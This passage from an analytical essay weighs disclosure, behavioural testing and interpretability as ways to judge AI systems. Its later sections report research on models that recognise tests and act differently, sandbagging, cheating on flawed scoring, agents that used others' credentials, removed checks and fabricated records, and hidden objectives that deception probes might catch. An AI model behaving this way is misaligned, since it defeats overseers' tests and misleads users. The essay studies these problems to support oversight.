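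Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people between 1997 and 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. The formula gives −3.9 − (−8.3) = +4.4, meaning that the rate fell by 4.4 cases per 100,000 less in Los Angeles than in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy at the time, and found "effects" of about the same size there too.

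In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the decline relative to the rest of California but agreed that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected the surrounding counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely because inspectors needed time to reach more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone, yet the estimated effect appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Adding two earlier years of data removed the evidence that grading had reduced admissions. The outbreak, which investigators linked mainly to a single large egg ranch, is the better explanation.

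Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. After New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants, Salmonella infections there fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This was another before-and-after comparison, open to the kind of error that occurred in Los Angeles. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, by Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, reports a randomised trial in King County, Washington, which introduced grades to different areas in random order and used the areas still waiting as the comparison. The trial found "no appreciable effects" on foodborne illness. It is stronger evidence than the New York figure, although serious cases are rare enough that a trial could miss a modest improvement.

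Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers may well have responded to the letter grades, and restaurants may well have responded to their customers. But higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003, and the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient. Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in hospital admissions to show that the improvement was real, and leniency is harder to rule out without that evidence.

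Restaurant grades also had advantages that a notice about AI would lack. Customers could see the grade at the door, compare it with the one across the street, and walk away. Owners could earn a better one. If every leading model carried the same statement that nobody fully understands it, the statement would not help a hospital choose between models or give a developer anything to improve. A graded measure of understanding might do both, but developers could then raise the grade without understanding their models any better. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A developer might likewise publish only the checks it expected its model to pass.

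### Trade secrets and false claims

A company can admit that nobody understands its model without revealing trade secrets. Companies often object that disclosure would reveal them, and this is a problem for more useful disclosures. Rivals would need information about a model's design in order to hold back together, but a developer would want to keep that information from them.

American law gives the objection some force. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) notes that the Supreme Court has recognised that a government must compensate the owner if it passes on trade secrets entrusted to it, and suggests that this could apply to algorithms. Tschider proposes keeping the algorithm secret but having the company disclose how it built the system, including its choice of training data, and having outsiders test the result. A rule could also let a regulator see more than the public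 does, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

If only developers who do not understand their models had to publish a warning, a developer could also avoid it by falsely claiming to understand its model. For example, a company might cite interpretability research and announce that it had labelled 90 per cent of its model's neurons, and many readers would take this to mean that it could explain 90 per cent of what the model does. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky use the term "transparency washing" for incomplete or misleading information that a company gives only to satisfy a demand for transparency.

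A developer may even mislead itself. Amodei warns against training a model on the results of interpretability tests, because the tests then stop being an independent check. The model may come to pass them while still having the problems they were meant to detect.

One remedy is to ask every developer the same questions, so that nobody gains by claiming an exemption, and to make anyone who claims a mechanistic understanding of a model prove it by experiment. Developers would probably still be tempted to assess themselves generously. The public inspectors who graded restaurants in Los Angeles may have become lenient, and they had less reason to be than developers assessing themselves would.

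### Human minds and unhelpful explanations

Nobody can trace a loan officer's decision through her brain cells, yet banks employ loan officers without warning the public. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics risk holding AI to a double standard. People justify their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, and on this view automated decisions should meet the same standard, not a higher one. Tschider describes a similar problem, which the legal scholar Jack Balkin calls the "substitution effect". When a computer replaces a person, people expect it to do what computers do and also to explain itself as a person would.

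This is a good argument against requiring a mechanistic explanation of every decision, but a weaker one against a duty to admit that no such explanation exists, which demands much less. The comparison with people is also imperfect. People know from long experience how other people err, lie and get tired, but little of that experience applies to a neural network. A loan officer's strange prejudice affects the applicants she sees, whereas a flaw in a widely used model can affect applicants at every bank that uses it. A loan officer may give a false reason for a decision, but the bank can question her, compare her account with her other decisions and dismiss her. A model's stated reasons are open to the same doubt as its chain of thought.

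Tschider has a different objection, which is that explanations may not protect people even when they are available. She argues partly that AI systems keep learning while in use, so an explanation of yesterday's decision may not fit today's algorithm. That applies poorly to today's language models, which change only when the developer releases a new version. Her other point, which applies fully to them, is that unfair or unsafe results often come from choices made around the algorithm, such as the training data, the goal and the way the developer corrects errors. For example, a home-management system trained only on houses in warm places may fail in a cold one, where the winter fire risk is higher, and a description of its calculations might not mention the climate at all.

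Yoo reaches a similar conclusion about code. A list of the variables in a lending model would show whether it used race directly, but might not show that it used a harmless-looking substitute for it. Race might also be included to correct a bias in the training data. He therefore wants disclosures to cover the data, the tests before release and the model's behaviour afterwards.

A notice saying that nobody can explain the model would tell the refused applicant that a confident account of why it refused her may be a guess. It would also tell her that she has good reason to ask for the model's error rate for people like her, or for a person to review her application. The notice would include neither that error rate nor a diagram of the model's circuits, and she would probably learn more from the error rate than from the diagram.

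## When is testing enough without understanding?

Some researchers think that if a developer has tested a model well, it doesn't matter much that nobody can explain it. A refused loan applicant may learn more from an error rate than from a diagram of circuits, and these researchers would say the same of everyone else. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) goes furthest. Its subtitle describes interpretability as neither necessary nor sufficient, and "black-box interaction", meaning experience of how a system responds, as necessary and sufficient. But that claim is about what makes people trust a system, and people sometimes trust things that don't deserve it. The case for testing therefore depends on how much tests can establish about the system itself.

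### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Regulators approve drugs on evidence from trials and don't require the company to know the mechanism. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine should judge AI systems the same way. Buijsman (2026) disagrees in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, and counts London among several writers who think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation.

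London starts from how little doctors know about the causes of disease. Where that knowledge is poor, an explanation of why a treatment should work is often less reliable than a trial that measures whether it does. Breast cancer surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. A hospital that chose a less accurate AI system because its doctors could follow the reasoning would therefore lose some correct diagnoses in exchange for an explanation that might be wrong.

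London wanted hospitals to use each system only for tasks it had been tested on, to compare it with usual care in trials on real patients, and to keep checking it afterwards, rather than trust any system with a good score. His argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque system when an understandable one is just as accurate, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

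A well-known objection to relying on testing alone concerns a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than others because, in the hospital's records, they had died less often. Doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. London replied that the model had correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that nobody had tested whether it could predict who needs care. That is right, but someone has to notice that these are different questions. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would object at once, while a trial of the model in actual use would reveal the problem, perhaps after patients had been harmed.

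### Kapoor's "fallacy of inscrutability"

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, makes a similar argument about AI in general. In an interview with VentureBeat, he called interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. He said many of the most effective safeguards work without examining the inside of the model. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous answers needs access only to the model's answers.

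*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists other controls of this type. Auditors can assess a system before and during use. Monitoring can alert people when the system departs from expected behaviour, and a circuit breaker can automatically stop the system when it crosses a set threshold.

These controls limit the damage when a model fails, so the model doesn't have to work every time. Suppose a model mishandles one request in 1,000 and a circuit breaker stops it after ten detected failures. If the monitor detects every failure, the circuit breaker will stop the model after about 10,000 requests and ten failures. If the monitor detects only one failure in ten, the circuit breaker will stop the model after about 100,000 requests and 100 failures. Either result may be acceptable when someone can correct the mistakes afterwards,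 as a bank can with a wrongly refused loan. A circuit breaker doesn't help with failures that nobody notices, and it helps little when a single failure does irreversible harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that models that are hard to understand are harder to test. Their example is the hospital software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In old records, a prescription indicated that the doctor already suspected sepsis, but on a ward the tool had to warn the doctor before then. Testing it on current patients would have exposed the error without anyone examining its internals, so the case supports better testing at least as much as better understanding.

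*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) used that phrase before Kapoor's interview, but for a somewhat different mistake. Kroll argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deployed it must have had reasons to think it fit for the purpose, and others can examine those reasons. He considered careful validation more important than mechanistic explanation, but he also wanted policy to make known the assumptions and choices behind a system and why its owners judged it adequate. On this view, a bank that cannot explain its lending model should still have to explain why it judged the model good enough to use. Someone can therefore believe that testing replaces understanding and still want developers to disclose a great deal.

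### What a clean test record proves

Nigam Shah of Stanford gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will die within 24 hours. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, he suggests it may be enough to know that nine of its last ten such predictions were right. But ten cases are so few that the true error rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

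The calculation is simplest when a model makes no errors at all. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of all uses, and a tester picks n uses at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 tests would be free of failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. If people use the model 100 million times, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 100,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a rate at that bound would still mean 100 failures in 100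 million uses.

One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. The developer could fix the fault, but could not then count the other 2,999 tests as passes for the new version, because the fix might have changed how the model behaves elsewhere. A good model may also fall short of the target. A model with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of passing three million tests in a row, while one with a rate of one in ten million has a 74 per cent chance.

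Computers can run three million prompts fairly quickly, but someone has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes per answer, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. A developer can use another AI model to mark the answers, but if that model misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

Testing works much better for common failures than for rare ones. A lender that follows 3,000 randomly chosen loans and sees 150 defaults can estimate the default rate at between about 4.2 and 5.8 per cent, which is precise enough for most business decisions. Rare failures matter less when each does little harm. A recipe assistant that suggests an unpleasant-tasting recipe once in 1,000 requests would not need another three million tests.

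### Drugs, credit models and AI agents

The 3/n bound is valid only if the tests resemble real use, the system stays the same afterwards, and it does not behave differently during testing. The tests also have to be independent of each other, because a tester may learn little more from 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions than from the original 30.

Drugs come closest to meeting these conditions. The molecule in the pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial, and it cannot detect that it is being tested. Patients and doctors know they are in a trial, and their expectations may affect the results, so researchers often hide from both who is receiving the real drug. The main weakness is that later patients often differ from those in the trial, and may be older or have other illnesses. Trials also miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, it would not appear in about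 three out of four trials with 3,000 people, which is one reason to keep collecting reports after approval.

A credit model mostly meets the conditions too. A lender can test it on old application forms, which look just like new ones, so the model has no way to detect a test. It also stays the same until the lender retrains it, although the economy and the applicants change. Kroll describes a model that learns to associate good clothes with creditworthiness. The association may hold in the lender's records, but applicants who found out about it could dress better without becoming more creditworthy.

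Ordinary tests of a credit model have a more serious gap. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it can't count its wrongful refusals, which are the errors that matter to a refused applicant. To measure those, it could approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse and see how many repay. Discrimination is easier to test for. Buijsman describes Krishnan's 2020 argument that people can identify bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without any explanation of the model.

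An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, may meet none of the three conditions. Its users set tasks that no tester thought of, and success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

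Developers also release new versions of agents, and the websites and tools that an agent uses change between releases. Even a small update can alter a model's behaviour. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please its users. There is also evidence that some models can detect tests, and a model that does may behave differently during them.

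The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 0.1 per cent of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, a 200-step task will contain at least one about 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Tests of single steps would therefore make the agent look far safer than it is. The bound also assumes that users choose requests the same way the testers did. An attacker looks for requests that cause failures, so one failure in a million random requests may be enough if the attacker can find and repeat it.

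### People who use the model's answers

Buijsman's main objection to London is that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions. A person usually decides whether to follow the system's advice, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with help from an AI system that was itself right 86 per cent of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their first answer in 72 per cent of cases.

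In one study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those given a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. If a developer had reported only each system's accuracy, an employer would have bought the wrong one.

Buijsman sees such results as a reason to want explanations, although he accepts that current ones typically fall short. Stanford HAI describes experiments at Microsoft Research in which explanations sometimes even led people to rely on a model that was wrong. A more direct remedy is to test the people and the system together. A hospital would compare what happens to patients when doctors have the system with what happens when they don't, much as in a drug trial. Buijsman's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a model's accuracy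 score than against relying on tests.

### Why aircraft are a poor analogy

Testing alone could not show that flight-control software is safe enough, so engineers also rely on their understanding of how it works. Airline passengers fly without that understanding, but this does not show that people can rely on an AI system no one understands, provided that it has passed enough tests.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculates how long such testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too little evidence for a reliable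 estimate.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In a program from an earlier experiment, five fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes in all to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

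The other shortcut is to have several programs check each other. Two checks that each miss one error in 1,000 would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. But when researchers had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A developer that uses one AI model to check another faces a similar problem, especially if both models learned from much the same text.

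Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which describes the levels of software reliability that people can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* likewise notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

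Aircraft certification therefore also includes inspecting the design. Engineers write down what the software must do and check that the design does it. Kroll gives the example of a rule that the matching surface on the aircraft must always respond when the pilot moves a control. Designers may meet this rule by fitting several actuators, so that the others still work if one breaks. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, called for formal mathematical validation of life-critical software and for designs simple enough to allow it. Nobody can check a large neural network this way, because training sets its weights without any written account of what each part should do.

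Most uses of AI do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and testers can run many AI systems through trials far faster than they can fly an aircraft. Butler and Finelli accepted that tests could establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly. Their result applies to a power station or an aircraft, where even an extremely rare failure could kill many people, but it is not a reason to avoid judging a translation tool by its tests.

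### Conditions for relying on tests

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence from a model's internals can help people decide whether to use the model, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to treat that evidence as the decisive condition for deployment. They compare an AI system to a surgeon. A hospital lets her operate without a theory of how her mind works, because it relies on her training and examinations, monitors her results, and can stop her from operating. They add that understanding a model may not be enough to correct it. In one clinical study, they report a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals revealed hazards and how well its answers dealt with them.

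They also call behavioural evidence "necessary but not sufficient", and set six conditions for each particular use of a model:

- Most real use falls within the purpose for which someone authorised the model.
- Someone can check the outputs.
- The deployer watches for failures and changes after release.
- A named organisation or person is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
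- The deployer has decided in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system.

Testing is enough only if the deployer meets every condition. An excellent test record cannot make up for the lack of an appeal process, so testing is not enough for a model that decides loans if applicants cannot appeal. The same model might be acceptable for drafting letters.

These conditions are stricter than the practice they draw on. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 approved AI medical devices in the United States, or 9 per cent, had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after approval. They also rate the rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice against these conditions. The ratings are meant only as an illustration, but each field scores low on at least one condition. If they are right about what safe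 use requires, society's existing reliance on experts and machines it cannot fully explain does not show that such reliance is safe.

Some uses of AI require little knowledge of the model's internals or its failure rate. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a separate program can check every step and reject the proof if any step is invalid. Engineers can also use a simple program that they understand to restrict what a model can do. A Mint column from January 2026 proposes this approach for an AI agent that trades currencies. The agent's owner would set limits on risk and monitor whether the agent stays within them, instead of asking why it made a trade. A bank could likewise block any payment above £500 that an agent tries to make. The limit would hold as long as the agent could not change the blocking program or move the money another way. It would not stop the agent from sending many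 small payments to the wrong people.

Konrad and colleagues make an exception for deception. They accept that examining a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to discover aims it conceals, and that this evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried and regard deception as an engineering problem to solve during development and use. For a credit model that only produces a score, the exception hardly matters. For an agent with access to a bank's payments, a clean test record could mean that the agent is safe or that it recognised the tests, and the bank could not find out which by running more of the same tests.

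## What can testing miss, and does looking inside find it?

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI agents to handle its payments. One has no aim beyond the tasks staff give it. The other would divert money if it were sure nobody was checking, but it recognises every test and behaves perfectly during it, so both agents have the same test results.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that much of AI regulation has this problem. Laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape its operators' control, and companies respond with test results. But tests cannot show whether a model has a hidden property if models with and without it would produce the same results. Seth and Sankarapu work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and their position paper argues for a change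 in policy but reports no new experiments.

### Claims that tests can and cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu do not dismiss testing. They think it is often adequate for narrow claims that testers can break into measurable parts, and they sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Claim about a model | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or error stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
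| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

"Needed" does not mean "enough". They say plainly that interpretability is not yet mature enough to settle the last two claims on its own.

The row on capability applies only when a model succeeds. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could do this on a person's instructions or on its own, for example to improve its chances of release. Seth and Sankarapu therefore list "bounded catastrophic capability", the claim that a model's most dangerous abilities stay within a limit,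 among the claims that behavioural tests cannot establish.

They call a safety claim "fragile" when no independent party can repeat the check under comparable conditions, or when what the testers saw does not support what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may still be true. The developer of the bank's first agent would be right to call it safe, but a clean test record would not show that it is.

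Their term "audit gap" describes the same problem in the rules. It is the difference between the level of access assumed by the evidence a rule accepts and the lower level that independent checkers can normally get. They rank access to a model on five levels, from asking it questions, through reading the company's documents and seeing some of the internals, to having all the weights and training data, with checks by a state body under legal powers at the top. They examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, seven of them closely, and none of the seven gave outsiders enough access to check every claim.

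The ratings need some caution. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the official texts, and they admit that a rating depends partly on what access they think a checker ought to have. In their worked example, a Californian law, the accepted evidence is the company's own tests and documents, which require no deep access. They find a gap because they think compliance depends on facts about hidden objectives that such evidence cannot establish. A regulator who thought the law required only an honest report would find a smaller gap, or none.

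Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests, combined with a written argument for why the product is safe. They reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a device can fail, and that engineers know those failures fairly well, but that neither is true of a large AI model. Another objection is that outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test models before release, so the solution is simply to give them more access. They reply that the access these bodies get is overwhelmingly to the models' behaviour.

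A more practical objection comes from researchers who work on AI control. They want developers to arrange each use of a model so that it could do little harm even if its aims were bad, as the bank does when it blocks large payments. Seth and Sankarapu say that control answers a different question, because it limits the damage if the safeguards hold and does not establish anything about the model. That is true, but the bank may care only about the damage. The distinction matters more when a developer tells the public that a model has no hidden aims, because a payment limit is no evidence for that. (The two remaining objections concern the weakness of interpretability itself, and are easier to judge after the evidence on probes.)

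### How much a passed check is worth

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new models have a hidden aim. A behavioural test catches only 5 of them, because the other 95 recognise the test and behave well. The 900 models without a hidden aim all pass. Of the 995 models that pass, 95 have a hidden aim, so a model that passes has a 9.5 per cent chance of having one, barely below the 10 per cent chance before the test.

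Now suppose that a probe that reads a model's activations catches 95 of the 100 models with a hidden aim and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Five models with a hidden aim pass, along with 891 harmless ones. The chance that a model that passed has a hidden aim is 5/896, or about 0.6 per cent.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | hidden aim) / P(pass | no hidden aim)

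Before either check, the odds that a model has a hidden aim are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Passing the test multiplies those odds by 0.95/1, and passing the probe multiplies them by 0.05/0.99. If a model with a hidden aim is as likely to pass a check as a model without one, the multiplier is 1 and the check provides no information, however long or expensive it was. This summarizes Seth and Sankarapu's argument.

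More testing helps only if a model that passes one test could still fail the next. Ten independent tests of this kind would lower the figure to about 6.2 per cent, but it would stay at 9.5 per cent if the same 95 models recognised all ten.

The probe's advantage depends just as heavily on its catch rate. If it caught half of the hidden aims instead of 95 per cent, a pass would still leave a 5.3 per cent chance that the model had one. If it caught one in twenty, it would be no better than the test. The two figures that matter most are therefore how often a model with a hidden aim would pass a test, and how often a probe would find the aim anyway. Researchers have some evidence on each, but nobody has measured either on a model that developed a hidden aim by itself.

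### What models do when they recognise a test

By 2025, AI models could often tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts, so those tests looked artificial to people too. Models and people both did worse on ordinary chats, where the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the reviewers scored 0.81. Every model guessed "test" too often, so a model that suspects a test may well be wrong.

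Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied this in 2025 with models they had trained to avoid covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the training cut covert actions across 26 kinds of test from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were probably in a test. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed those remarks and fell when they added similar ones. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models behaving better when they thought they were being tested, and the experiment could not show how much of it would survive in real use.

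Developers may be strengthening this habit without meaning to. OpenAI found that as training to improve capabilities went on, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen, even in games. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this "metagaming" in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

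Models can look less safe in tests than in real use, contrary to what the evidence so far would suggest. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) measured how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable moments of real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

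The results depended on what the models guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. When it guessed that it had to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in the material an agent reads), it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for a planted one. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this effect directly. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

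This study is the best evidence available on the gap between tests and use, because it includes real use and an intervention. But Infobae notes that the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The study also concerns warnings, and a model that ignores a warning because it misread the purpose of the test isn't concealing anything. If a model were acting to pass a test so that it would be released, guessing that purpose correctly would help it. The study therefore shows that tests can err in either direction, but it neither strengthens nor weakens Seth and Sankarapu's worry about concealment.

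A test can keep some of its value even when models recognise it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models which scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to compare two models, even though the score misstates how often either will misbehave.

Other results from 2026 also vary with how a model interprets the situation. A Google DeepMind team found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognized a scenario as artificial. The effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for", the team wrote, as quoted in Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle.

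*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control robots, offers weaker evidence for the older finding that models act more safely when they suspect a test. In hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of episodes that called for a single reply and 6 per cent of those where they steered the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. This is a correlation, and the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but poured the chemical after deciding that the test probably required it.

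A small experiment suggests that newer models may respond more to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the task opened with a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes a couple of days' work in one test environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found that a bare statement about testing had no significant effect, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the test's purpose.

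The same model almost never cheated in most of the other environments that peralice had built to tempt models into cheating, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Someone who had seen only the purpose-built tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

These percentages don't show that one model is more aware than another, because they come from different tasks, and some count remarks while others count behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, insist that claims about evaluation awareness must state their conditions, denominators and scoring. Exame (2026) adds that when a model writes that it suspects a test, this does not prove that it meant to hide anything.

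Tests also miss things simply because nobody thought to test for them. While staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Tests can miss such failures even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and a probe would have helped only if someone had known what to look for.

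### Looking for an aim that researchers planted

Nobody has a confirmed example of a model that formed a hidden aim in ordinary training and concealed it, so researchers create examples deliberately. The exercise Amodei described, in which teams searched for a planted flaw, was one of these auditing games. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues in March 2025, describes a game in which the flaw was a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu treat it as the main positive case for looking inside, because the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the training data.

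The losing team also lacked the training data, so the comparison does not show whether the winners succeeded by examining the model's internals or by reading that data. Training data may be especially revealing in a game like this, because whoever plants an objective has to put something into the data to produce it. An objective that arose by accident from millions of ordinary examples might leave no such trace.

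The game shows that people with enough access can detect a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu also cite later work from Anthropic, including a January 2026 report that an audit before release can catch an "overt saboteur". That is encouraging, but a model that hides its sabotage is harder to catch than one that sabotages its work openly.

Behavioural testing can find some concealed behaviour without examining a model's internals. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways in which another model misbehaves, adjusting each attempt in response to the last. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that stood in their way, and made up replacement records without telling the user, which is deception in any ordinary sense.

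Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without evidence from the model's internals. OpenAI's examples don't meet that condition, because anyone can find fabricated records by comparing them with the originals. The payment agent is a harder case because it has not yet done anything wrong, so there are no fabricated records to find.

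### Deception probes

A probe might catch that agent if its activations differ when it is hiding something. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with linear probes that score each response for deception. Depending on the scenario, a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of honest ones.

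The 95 per cent in the worked example above is the low end of that range, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the share of deceptive *responses* that a probe caught. In the example, the figure stands for the share of *models* with a hidden aim that a probe would catch. A model that intends to divert money next year but answers today's questions truthfully produces no deceptive response for the probe to detect. It may not even represent the plan in its activations until it is time to act.

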